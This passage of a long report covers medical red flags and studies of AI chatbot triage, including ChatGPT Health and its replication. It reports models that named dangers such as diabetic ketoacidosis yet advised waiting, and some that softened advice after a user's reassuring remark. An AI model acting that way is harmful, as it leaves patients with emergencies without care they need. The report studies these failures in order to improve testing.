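| Unexplained weight loss | 1.87 | 0.37% | 16 | 4,400 |
| History of cancer | 7.25 | 1.4% | 64 | 4,400 |
| Weight loss and history of cancer | 10.25 | 2.0% | 5 | 240 |
| Weight loss or history of cancer | 4.4 | 0.9% | 75 | 8,500 |

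(The last row is calculated from the three above it.)

Most of the spine centre's cancer patients were over 50, but so were two-thirds of all its patients, so being over 50 did little to distinguish those with cancer. This is partly because the centre's patients were older, with an average age of 57, according to NEJM Journal Watch. In the Sydney cohort, only 34% of patients without cancer were over 50. If 72% of people with spinal cancer there were over 50, as at the spine centre, the likelihood ratio would be 2.1. Age may therefore be more useful to an assistant with mostly young users than it was at the spine centre, though still not very useful.

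A history of cancer is the only red flag that studies consistently support, because most cancers found in the spine have spread from elsewhere. *When Is Imaging Appropriate for a Patient With Low Back Pain?* (Lancaster, Goldman and colleagues, 2020) cites research that puts its likelihood ratio between 6.4 and 15.3. Downie and colleagues put the risk for a patient with this history at 7% in primary care, using a higher base rate of 0.5% and one of the higher ratios, and at 33% in an emergency department.

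Weight loss together with a history of cancer is stronger evidence still, but its sensitivity is only 2.5%, so an assistant that waited for both would miss 195 of the 200 cancers. The absence of flags is not reassuring either. Patients with no history of cancer still have a risk of 0.14%, compared with 0.2% before their history is known, and 64% of the spine centre's patients with spinal cancer had no associated flag.

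### Any flag or all flags

A rule can require any one flag from a list or several together, and the choice can matter more than what is on the list. Henschke and colleagues built a rule for fractures from four features: being female, being over 70, significant trauma and prolonged use of corticosteroids, which weaken bone. The Johns Hopkins Arthritis Center gives its accuracy. Having any one feature had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 50%, so it caught seven of the eight fractures and flagged about 580 people without one. The strict version caught three fractures and flagged almost nobody else. (The Hopkins summary omits sex and describes the strict version as all three remaining features, but Downie and colleagues describe it as any three of the four.)

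Downie and colleagues calculate that a patient who meets the strict version has a 90% chance of a fracture. The confidence interval runs from 34% to 99% because so few patients had fractures. Even at 34%, such a patient needs an X-ray. But failing to meet the strict version should not reassure anyone, since five of the eight patients with fractures did not meet it.

For cancer, Notarangelo and colleagues report that a "combination" of age over 50, a history of cancer, weight loss and failure to improve after a month has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 60%. "Combination" must mean at least one of the four, because few people with spinal cancer have all of them. The rule would flag about 39,900 people without cancer in the table's 100,000. A model that required all four would miss nearly every cancer.

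A cheap test can make an "any" rule more practical, as the stool test does for bowel cancer. In *Cancer as a cause of back pain*, Deyo and Diehl (1988) studied 1,975 walk-in patients, 13 of whom had cancer. Their procedure combined patients' histories with a blood test for inflammation, the erythrocyte sedimentation rate (ESR). It would have sent 22% of patients for an X-ray, including all 13 with cancer, and about 3% of those X-rayed would have had the disease. But they designed the procedure around those same 13 patients, and with so few cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as 75%.

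An assistant can multiply the likelihood ratios of whatever red flags a patient has, instead of acting on any single flag or waiting for all of them. This assumes that the flags are independent. For weight loss and a history of cancer, multiplying the separate ratios gives 13.6, while the measured ratio for the combination is 10.25, with a confidence interval of 3.6 to 29.2 that includes the multiplied figure. Most other combinations have not been measured well.

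### What false alarms lead to

Some guidelines tell doctors to order a scan if a patient has even one flag. Downie and colleagues call this "unwise", since it would mean scanning most people with back pain. A Western Australian guideline of this kind lists pain in the upper or middle back as a flag, though such pain has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for cancer.

X-rays and CT scans expose patients to radiation, and any scan costs money and can cause worry. Scans can also lead to unnecessary care, which Lancaster and colleagues list with cost and radiation among the harms of inappropriate imaging. Many people with no back pain have worn or bulging discs, so a scan ordered to rule out cancer will often show something that looks like an explanation. The patient may then have injections or surgery for a disc that was not causing the pain, or start to treat a healthy back as fragile.

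*Low Back Pain in Primary Care* (Huffman, 2001) summarises an analysis of what 11 strategies for finding spinal cancer would cost. Scanning every patient found the most cancers, at an average of $49,814 each, but each extra cancer it found compared with the next most effective strategy cost $624,781. Scanning only patients with a history of cancer or an abnormal X-ray cost $10,706 per cancer found. Requiring both an abnormal X-ray and a raised ESR lowered this to $5,283, but missed more than half the cancers. The prices are 25 years old, but the pattern should still hold.

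Doctors already order many scans that guidelines advise against. Lancaster and colleagues cite a meta-analysis covering 1.2 million patients, in which 34% of lumbar imaging was inappropriate because the patient had no sign of serious disease. In the same analysis, 65.6% of patients with red flags did not get appropriate imaging. Some of this must be neglect, but a doctor who ordered no scan may have been right if the only flag was that the patient was over 50.

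### The case for keeping the flags

Swiontkowski, who edits the journal that published the spine-centre study, rejects the "rigid application" of red-flag questions but thinks the concept behind them remains valid. A list makes doctors ask questions they might otherwise skip. *The use of red flags during the referral chain* examined the records of 389 patients who later had surgery for cancer that had spread to the spine. Before the diagnosis, each healthcare provider had documented an average of 36.9% of five red flags, and night pain was recorded only 8.5% of the time. Gaps this large suggest that doctors often did not ask, though they may sometimes have asked without writing anything down.

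Clinicians' unaided judgement was not clearly better than the flags. In the Sydney cohort, clinicians suspected a serious condition in 11 patients at the first visit and were right about five. That accuracy is impressive, but they missed the other six patients who had a serious condition, more than half of the total.

Cauda equina syndrome is the strongest reason to keep some red flags. Without prompt surgery, it can permanently damage bladder and bowel control, sexual function and the use of the legs. Lancaster and colleagues list its warning signs as sudden inability to pass urine, leaking from an overfull bladder, loss of bowel control, numbness in the area that would touch a saddle, and spreading or worsening leg weakness. A patient may not connect a numb groin with back pain, or may be too embarrassed to mention it.

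### When a flag should bind an assistant

Pauker and Kassirer's threshold can be turned into a test for a single flag. Acting on the flag does more good than harm if

likelihood ratio > (H / B) ÷ (odds of disease before the flag)

Suppose that going to the emergency department tonight helps a person with cauda equina syndrome 500 times as much as it harms a person without it, the same ratio as for the sudden headache. At the military study's base rate of 1 in 6,500, a red flag must then have a likelihood ratio of about 13 to justify the trip. At the primary care estimate of 0.08%, which Rhon and colleagues also cite, 2.5 would be enough. Researchers have not measured the accuracy of the syndrome's red flags well, but new saddle numbness together with being unable to pass urine is so unusual in ordinary back pain that its likelihood ratio is very probably above 13. An assistant should treat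 that combination as binding and send the patient to hospital, however low its own estimate of the risk.

For spinal cancer, suppose an early appointment helps a patient who has cancer 100 times as much as it harms one who doesn't. The ratio is lower because finding cancer after it has spread seldom leads to a cure, although treatment may prevent paralysis. At a base rate of 0.2%, a red flag needs a likelihood ratio of at least 5 to justify an early appointment. A history of cancer meets that threshold, so an assistant should advise anyone who has it and develops new back pain to see a doctor soon. Weight loss, night pain and being over 50 each fall below it. If cancer is only half as common among people who ask a chatbot, the required likelihood ratio doubles to 10, and a history of cancer becomes a borderline case.

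Whether a flag passes can depend on its wording. Cochrane's *Use of red flags to screen for vertebral fractures* reports likelihood ratios for corticosteroid use in primary care ranging from about 4 to 48.5. Downie and colleagues attribute the difference to how steroid use was defined. The chance of a fracture was 33% with prolonged use and 4% with any use, though both estimates are very imprecise. A binding rule about steroids should therefore specify how long the patient must have taken them, and the assistant has to ask. Similarly, a rule about bladder trouble should require that it is new, or it will send many older people with long-standing problems to hospital.

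A flag that fails the test can still contribute to the assistant's estimate or prompt another question, and it may matter for a different disease. Unexplained weight loss adds little to the suspicion of spinal cancer, but in a 62-year-old it can still warrant urgent investigation under NG12, whether or not the patient has back pain.

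## The ChatGPT Health triage test and its replication

An assistant can recognise a red flag and still advise too little care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) found examples of this in ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026. The researchers, most of them at Mount Sinai in New York, tested it between 9 and 11 January. It under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, but these covered only two medical conditions. A replication with other models found under-triage rates from 17% to 50%, depending on how the case was worded and how the models had to answer.

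### Sixty cases in sixteen versions

The researchers wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and blood results. Three physicians chose the right level of care for each of the 60 resulting vignettes: A (monitor at home), B (see a doctor in the next few weeks), C (see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours) or D (go to the emergency department now). They settled on a single level for 30 "clear" vignettes and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the 30 "edge" vignettes.

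Each vignette then appeared in 16 conditions, which combined four variations. The patient was white or Black, a man or a woman, did or did not mention an obstacle such as poor insurance, and did or did not repeat someone else's opinion of the symptoms. That gave 960 responses. ChatGPT Health was told to use only the information provided, explain its answer in at most 150 words, choose one letter and state its confidence. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally have asked questions.

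These are the results for the clear vignettes:

| Correct level of care | Responses | Correct | Too little care | Too much care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

When ChatGPT Health over-triaged people who could have stayed at home, it usually told them to book an appointment, and it never sent them to the emergency department. Some of this advice is defensible. Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplementary tables show that 31 of the 83 over-triaged responses concerned bright red rectal bleeding in a young adult, and 19 concerned blood in the urine after exercise. By the earlier calculation, a routine appointment is reasonable for a 35-year-old who has bled repeatedly, but unnecessary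 after a single streak of blood. The physicians labelled both cases as safe to monitor at home. They had therefore already decided that the low base rate should outweigh the red flag, so any assistant that put the flag first would be marked wrong.

Test results greatly changed the advice for patients with minor illness. ChatGPT Health over-triaged home-care cases in 95% of responses when it had only symptoms and history, but in 34% when it also had findings such as test results. It always told a man with a sore throat and a negative strep test to stay at home. Without the test result, it advised a higher level of care in 13 of 16 responses. Few people who ask a chatbot about a sore throat have a test result, so the 95% figure is probably closer to what they would experience.

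### Answers that named the danger

Of the 33 under-triaged emergency responses, 28 concerned a 36-year-old man with asthma. He had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used his rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In one version he also had slightly raised carbon dioxide in his blood, which can mean a patient is tiring and no longer breathing effectively. ChatGPT Health called this "an early sign you're not ventilating well". It then advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, partly because he was "still speaking in full sentences". It under-triaged him in 13 of 16 responses to this version and 15 of 16 responses to the version without the carbon dioxide result.

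The other five responses concerned diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. DKA can kill within days, and Ramaswamy and colleagues treat even a mild case as an emergency. The patient was a 23-year-old man with type 1 diabetes who was very thirsty and slightly nauseous. Given only his symptoms, ChatGPT Health sent him to the emergency department all 16 times. When it also had blood results that met the definition of DKA, it did so only 11 times out of 16. The other five responses cited normal results or his being alert and able to drink, and published extracts show that at least four of them named DKA. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a general pattern in which the tool recognised dangerous findings but still reassured the patient.

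In terms of the threshold model, ChatGPT Health identified the likely problem but gave too little weight to the harm of waiting. Escalation rules are meant to prevent this error. A rule that sent everyone with suspected DKA to hospital would have corrected at least four of the five responses, and a developer could apply it automatically whenever a draft answer mentioned DKA. The asthma case needs a more specific rule, perhaps one triggered by repeated inhaler use without full relief, but clinicians would first have to agree on the exact trigger.

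Experiments by Yamin and colleagues on the same cases support this explanation. GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health at the time, ranked the cases well. When the researchers told it that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it referred rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. But weighing the harms differently does not explain everything, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed, even accounting for its reluctance to refer. OpenAI has not disclosed the instructions and safeguards it added to the model, and the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer available.

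How often ChatGPT Health fails in this way is much less certain. The 64 emergency responses came from four vignettes, each presented 16 times with small changes. In the published peer-review file, a reviewer objected that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if those changes hardly affect its answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues had added four textbook emergencies at the reviewers' prompting: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Across both sets, it under-triaged 17% of emergencies, compared with 52% in the first set alone. They tested the extra cases on 27 January, possibly on a newer version of the model. Neither percentage estimates how often real users would be under-triaged, because that depends on which emergencies they bring to a chatbot.

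The model's stated confidence did not help identify its mistakes. It averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and among answers to the same vignette, it did not predict which were correct.

ChatGPT Health also showed a banner offering a crisis line to people with suicidal thoughts, a safeguard that resembles an escalation rule. The banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 responses, but in none after the researchers added normal blood results. It also appeared more reliably for a patient who had not considered a method than for patients who had. OpenAI has not explained what triggers the banner. An escalation rule gives little protection if the software cannot reliably detect the finding that should trigger it.

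### What a friend's opinion changed

Winters's lawyers accuse ChatGPT of persuading him to disregard other people's concern. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether other people's opinions affected ChatGPT Health's recommendations by having the patient report one in half the conditions, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". In edge cases, ChatGPT Health changed its recommendation in 32 of 240 responses with such a remark and 8 of 240 without one. The published odds ratio, the factor by which a remark multiplied the odds of a change, was 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). The raw counts give about 4.5. The published figure is higher because it comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between vignettes.

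The paper's abstract links this result to friends and family who minimise symptoms, but the odds ratio covers changes in either direction, and some of the remarks were false alarms. Only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 changes that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians considered acceptable. In clear cases that needed care within 48 hours or sooner, ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 13% of responses with a remark and 18% without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test therefore shows that a remark can change a borderline decision, but not that reassurance from a friend makes ChatGPT Health miss clear emergencies.

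Race, sex and obstacles to care had no statistically significant effect on ChatGPT Health's recommendations, but the sample was too small to rule out an effect. The results are compatible with Black patients being under-triaged anywhere from 8 percentage points less often than white patients to 14 points more often.

### The same cases in four formats

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues asked how much of the result came from the test itself. They ran the 60 vignettes on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using only the version of each in which the patient was a white man and there was no obstacle and no remark. They could not test ChatGPT Health because it was not available in Australia.

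They presented each case in four formats. One was the original message. Another kept the original wording but removed the instructions about how to answer, so the model could reply freely. For the other two, they rewrote the case as a patient might put it, without changing the facts. One of these let the model reply freely, and the other asked for a single letter. A physician checked the rewritten messages, and two language models acted as judges, converting the free answers into letters. The table shows how often the six models together recommended the emergency department for the four emergency vignettes. Where it gives two numbers, the judges disagreed.

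| Emergency vignette | Original message | Original wording, free answer | Patient's wording, free answer | Patient's wording, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKA, with blood results | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 1 or 5 of 6 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with findings | 12 of 12 | 5 or 6 of 6 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
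| Under-triaged overall | 17% | 35% | 50% | 21% |

With the original message, every error concerned the asthma patient without findings. ChatGPT Health made one error in four on the same version of these four vignettes. Across all 60 vignettes, it was correct 80.0% of the time, compared with 81.8% for the six other models, so its performance was not unusually poor.

The advice in the free answers was much safer than a 50% miss rate implies, so the rate is weaker support for the original headline than it appears. Every answer that was counted as a miss recommended care within 48 hours, and most recommended it the same day. The models typically told the patient with symptoms of DKA to check his glucose and ketones immediately, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he could not measure them. The scale has no level for same-day care, and the judges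 had been told to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it, so they recorded this advice as "within 24–48 hours".

Of the 720 free-text answers to the rewritten messages, 60% advised more urgent care only if something the model did not know was true, and 37% asked the patient at least one question. Conditional advice can be safe if the patient can check the condition quickly and knows what to do otherwise. It is riskier if the patient has to judge whether his breathing has got worse, and a single-letter answer cannot record this difference.

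The correct answer for the asthma patient is also in doubt. The physician who checked a sample of the free answers did not agree that the patient had to go to the emergency department immediately. If the physician was right, only the five DKA responses remain as clear failures, out of 32. But this was one physician, an author of the replication, against three in the original study. Ramaswamy and colleagues also cite asthma guidelines to support their label. Their case is stronger for the version with raised carbon dioxide than for the one with symptoms alone.

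### Why an earlier experiment pointed the other way

An earlier version of the replication paper reported a different experiment and concluded that the failures came from the format, "not model capability". Five models answered 17 cases, either in an exam-style format like the original or as free replies to messages in a patient's words. Accuracy was 63.6% in the exam-style format and 70.1% in free replies. For an asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 responses when it had to choose a letter, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none, but each did so in all 25 free replies. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

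In the newer experiment, free replies to the patient's wording were slightly less accurate than answers to the original message, at 78.7% against 81.8%. Fraile Navarro and colleagues give three reasons for the reversal. First, they had used language models to write the 17 cases, and some were easier to recognise. The DKA patient, for instance, had gone three days without insulin, was vomiting and had fruity-smelling breath. Second, they had changed several things at once, including the instructions given to the model before the message. Third, much of the apparent loss arose when the judges converted longer answers to a letter, since the patient's wording produced 84.4% accuracy when the models answered with a letter themselves. The latest version of the paper no longer argues that natural conversation restores triage accuracy.

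The newer experiment still cannot separate the quality of the advice from the way it was scored, because each format produced a new response. A model that wrote "be seen today" and later chose "emergency department now" may have changed its advice, or it may have expressed the same advice on a scale with no better option. Researchers would have to score the same response in several ways to tell the difference. The formats also differed in whether the model could explain itself before choosing, and the two judges affected only the free answers. The experiment tested six models directly, so its results may not apply to a health product built on one of them.

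In a further trial, the researchers told the models to reason like an experienced clinician and to separate how serious a condition might be from how urgently it needed care. GPT-5.3 Instant then reached 90.0% on the rewritten cases, the highest score in the paper, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 66.7%. Each model answered each case only once, so the exact figures are unreliable, but developers cannot assume that an instruction that improves one model will improve another.

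OpenAI made a similar complaint about the original study. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company said ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their vignettes were, if anything, too easy, because real patients leave things out. Both could be right, since follow-up questions would help in some cases and missing information would hurt in others, but a test with one complete message measures neither effect.

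### Tests that find too much caution

Other studies have mostly found that chatbots advise too much care. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave 22 OpenAI models 45 cases that real people had described online, ten times each, and had them choose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. The best model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time, but always choosing non-emergency care would have scored 67%, because it was the right answer in 30 of the 45 cases.

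Most errors were in cases where self-care would have been enough. Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-5.2 with reasoning made 217 errors, and 216 of them were over-triage, meaning that it recommended more urgent care than was needed. Every model except GPT-5 recognised both emergencies in every run, but there were only two because the researchers had matched the mix of cases to what people ask online.

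A test with two emergencies can reward the wrong behaviour, because missing one hardly lowers an assistant's score. When Kopka and colleagues took the least urgent of each model's ten answers, accuracy rose by an average of 4 percentage points. Taking the most urgent lowered it by 6 points, though a developer might well prefer that answer for a dangerous disease. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* describes a prompt that raised accuracy on self-care cases from 13% to 30%, but also led the models to miss 2% of emergencies instead of none.

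In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) collected answers from four models to 227 questions that patients had sent to online doctors. Of the 908 answers, 97% indicated that the patient should consult a professional, although a third of the questions were of low urgency. Users can learn very little from a mention of a doctor if nearly every answer includes one, but the models did use more urgent language for more urgent questions.

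The scoring method also affects the results. Reis and colleagues classified each answer by the strongest referral it contained, while Fraile Navarro and colleagues' judges looked for the main recommendation. A reply that told a patient to be seen today, and to go to hospital if his ketones were high, would count as an urgent referral under the first method but as a missed emergency under the second.

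*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found that the chatbots under-triaged emergencies in 23 of 415 responses (5.5%), while 97% of all their errors were recommendations for more urgent care than needed. In the missed emergencies, the chatbots often identified that the patient was deteriorating badly but advised waiting because a classic sign, such as active suicidal intent, was absent. ChatGPT Health had made the same kind of mistake with the asthma patient.

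Newer models also miss some emergencies. On respiratory questions, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports under-triage in 4 of 50 high-risk responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 of 50 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 of 50 from Grok 4.1. On the Mount Sinai cases, Yamin and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94% to 100% of emergencies and sent 12% to 28% of the other patients to the emergency department unnecessarily. Across the studies, chatbots over-triage minor complaints, as ChatGPT Health did, and usually recognise textbook emergencies. The results differ most for illnesses that are becoming dangerous but do not yet look dramatic.

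### What a fair test needs

A fair triage test has to report both missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals, and specify how much worse one is than the other. An assistant that sends everyone to hospital would get a perfect score if the test reported only missed emergencies. Overall accuracy alone is also inadequate, because it counts a missed case of diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA) the same as an unnecessary appointment.

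Suppose assistant A behaves like ChatGPT Health, missing 52% of emergencies and sending 10% of other patients to the emergency department. Assistant B misses 6% and sends 28%, the worst figures in Yamin and colleagues' ranges for newer models. Among the 64 emergencies and 512 other cases that they analysed, B misses about 29 fewer emergencies but makes about 92 more unnecessary referrals. B is better if a miss is more than about 3 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. If only 1 user in 100 has an emergency, that threshold rises to about 39 times. Most people would probably still choose B, since the missed patients could die, but a test with too many emergencies makes the choice look easier than it is. Researchers should state the mix of cases and show the results for several weightings of misses against unnecessary referrals.

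Researchers need matched cases that differ only in the red flag to find out whether an assistant responds to the flag and not just to the general tone of a message. For example, two patients might have the same back pain, but only one has new numbness in the saddle area. If the assistant sends both to hospital, it has not used the flag. Weilnhammer and colleagues came close to this design by writing each of 28 kinds of psychiatric case at four levels of urgency. The pairs in the Mount Sinai test served a different purpose, since both versions had the same correct answer and one had less information. As Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out, someone with established type 1 diabetes would normally have a glucose reading to report, so the version without one describes an unlikely patient.

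The matched cases should include red flags that warrant escalation even when disease is unlikely, as well as red flags that predict almost nothing, such as night pain in someone with back pain. Otherwise an assistant could pass by escalating for every red flag on a list.

Tests should measure the effect of user pressure on its own, with separate comparisons for reassurance and alarm, and should include clear emergencies. In a small trial with the original messages, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 sent the patient with symptoms of DKA to the emergency department in all 8 versions without someone else's opinion, but in only 1 of the 8 that included one. This effect is far larger than the one found for ChatGPT Health, although Claude answered each version only once. A single remark is also mild pressure compared with the months of conversation in Winters's case. *Evaluation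 of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tests a related difficulty, unusual cases with misleading cues. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) reports that even irrelevant changes of wording can affect strong models' answers.

Researchers also need to run each case several times. An assistant that misses an emergency in 1 run out of 10 has a 90% chance of passing a single run and a 35% chance of passing all ten. In Kopka and colleagues' test, one model gave both right and wrong answers to 44% of the cases. But repeating cases doesn't replace adding new ones. Even if an assistant handles every emergency correctly, a test needs about 60 different emergencies to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of such cases. The Mount Sinai test had six emergency scenarios.

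All these measurements depend on clinicians agreeing about the correct answer. The three Mount Sinai physicians agreed almost perfectly, but they had also written the study and worked from the same guidelines. When Weilnhammer and colleagues had 50 clinicians rate their cases independently, two clinicians rating the same case chose the same triage level only 63% of the time. At least three-quarters of the raters agreed on a single level for 62 of the 112 cases. Researchers can limit claims about missed emergencies to cases with that much agreement and accept a range of answers for the rest. This makes the results more trustworthy, but it also removes many of the difficult cases in which an assistant most needs good judgement. For those cases, what eventually happened to real patients may be the better standard.

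Finally, the assistant should be able to answer in its own words and ask questions before anyone scores its advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's replies in advance, so that every model that asks gets the same information. The scale should include same-day care, and clinicians should judge whether an ordinary reader would know what to do next. Models may still fail to ask questions when they are allowed to. In Hua, Na and Ayubcha's *CARE-Bench* (2026), models told to be brief, safe and action-oriented asked for more information in only about a third of the cases where they should have.

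## The Oxford trial and red flags that are never mentioned

An escalation rule can apply only to findings the assistant knows about, and people often don't know which of their symptoms matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when ordinary people have to supply the facts.

### What people told the models

The Oxford-led researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten written scenarios. Each scenario described someone ill at home and mixed the important symptoms with irrelevant details. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

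The researchers randomly assigned participants to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the NHS's. The researchers also gave the complete scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
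| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

People using a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and they were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

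The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the whole scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations with participants. Part of this gap comes from facts that participants left out, although they may also have asked vaguer questions than the researchers did. Participants failed to pass on at least half of the useful suggestions they received. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them relevant, and the conditions participants chose were hardly more likely to be relevant. An assistant can recover missing symptoms by asking better questions, but it also has to make its advice hard to misread.

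Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and in 9 of those 16 the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. Several people mainly asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model could usefully say. One participant deliberately held back information to test the model's suggestions.

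Two participants sent very similar messages about the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026), Bean said the participant sent to emergency care had written "the worst headache I've ever had". Both had read the same description, so the other participant could probably have confirmed the red flag if the model had asked.

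According to Riddle, OpenAI objected that the study used an older version of ChatGPT. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now out of date. Participants were reading about symptoms they did not have. A real patient may be too frightened or ill to write clearly, but can answer questions that the scenarios do not cover. The exact percentages may therefore not hold today, but newer models still depend on users to describe the symptoms.

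The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants. These simulated participants named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real ones, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. Most newer tests of how well assistants ask questions use simulated or scripted patients, so they probably overstate how well assistants would do with the public.

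### Unmentioned is not absent

When a patient has not mentioned a symptom, an assistant can wrongly treat this as a denial. The size of the error is easy to calculate. Suppose that 1% of people who report a new, severe headache have a subarachnoid haemorrhage. Suppose also that the headache reached its worst within seconds in 95% of those with a haemorrhage and 10% of those without. (All these figures are invented.)

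If the patient says that the pain built up slowly, the likelihood ratio is 0.05 / 0.90, or about 0.06, and the risk falls to 0.06%. But suppose the patient says nothing about the onset, and only half of those whose pain was sudden would mention it unprompted. Then 52.5% of people with a haemorrhage and 95% of people without one would say nothing. The likelihood ratio is 0.55, and the risk falls only to 0.56%.

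The earlier threshold for sending someone with a possible haemorrhage to hospital tonight was a 0.2% risk. Patients who deny a sudden onset fall below that threshold, but those who haven't said whether the onset was sudden are still above it. An assistant that treats their silence as a denial will underestimate the risk tenfold and give the wrong advice.

The assistant should ask how quickly the pain reached its worst. A sudden onset raises the risk to about 9%, and a slow one lowers it to 0.06%. A question is worth asking when its possible answers would put the risk on different sides of the threshold for action. So an assistant can skip most of what a doctor might ask out of thoroughness, but it must ask about any red flag that would change its advice.

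Models seem to be poor at noticing that they lack such information. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a test in which researchers gradually removed details from the patient histories in 1,000 simulated headache consultations. With the full history, models recognised in 5.2% of cases that they could not yet decide. With a fifth of the information left, they did so in only 13.8% of cases, and they did not consider a wider range of diagnoses.

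### One question about vomiting

Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, give an example in which a missing fact matters a great deal. In July 2026 they told ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) that they were throwing up and that it might be food poisoning. It suggested small sips of fluid and bland food such as toast and bananas, listed seven reasons to seek urgent care, and ended with four questions. Underlying medical conditions were the last reason on the list and came up again in the third question. A patient who stopped reading after the advice about food would miss both mentions and probably go to bed.

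Suppose the assistant instead replies with one question about whether he has any long-term illness or takes regular medicine. He says he has a "sugar problem" and skipped his shot because he wasn't eating. The assistant then tells him that vomiting after missed insulin can mean diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), that he should not try to sleep it off, and that he needs to go to an emergency department now.

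To use invented figures, suppose that 300 of every 100,000 adults who report vomiting have skipped their insulin, and that 60 of those 300 are developing DKA, as are 15 of the other 99,700. Before the question, his risk is 0.075%. If the benefit of going to hospital tonight is again 500 times the harm, the threshold is 0.2%, so advice to stay at home is reasonable. His answer raises the risk to 20%. If he had said that he was otherwise healthy and took no medicine, the risk would have fallen to about 0.015%.

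Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues then tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four cases like this. Without special instructions, the models' first replies gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions in 9 of 12 runs. A short instruction to ask first about the facts most likely to change the urgency reduced this to 0 of 12. Even without the instruction, all three models responded with warnings and questions to a patient whose first message was "chest hurt". They were less careful when the first message sounded harmless, which is when an unmentioned red flag is most likely to lead to wrong advice.

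A general instruction to ask questions led the models to ask more, but not always the decisive one. With the instruction, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about major medical conditions in its first reply, and none asked specifically about diabetes or insulin. In separate runs, a simulated patient revealed facts only in response to questions. Before the script made him mention his insulin, his diabetes came up in one of three runs without the instruction and in none of three with it. With another patient, whose calf hurt after a long car journey, the models learned of the journey in all six runs. The study had only four cases and one run per condition, so it cannot show how often models miss the decisive question.

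### How often models ask

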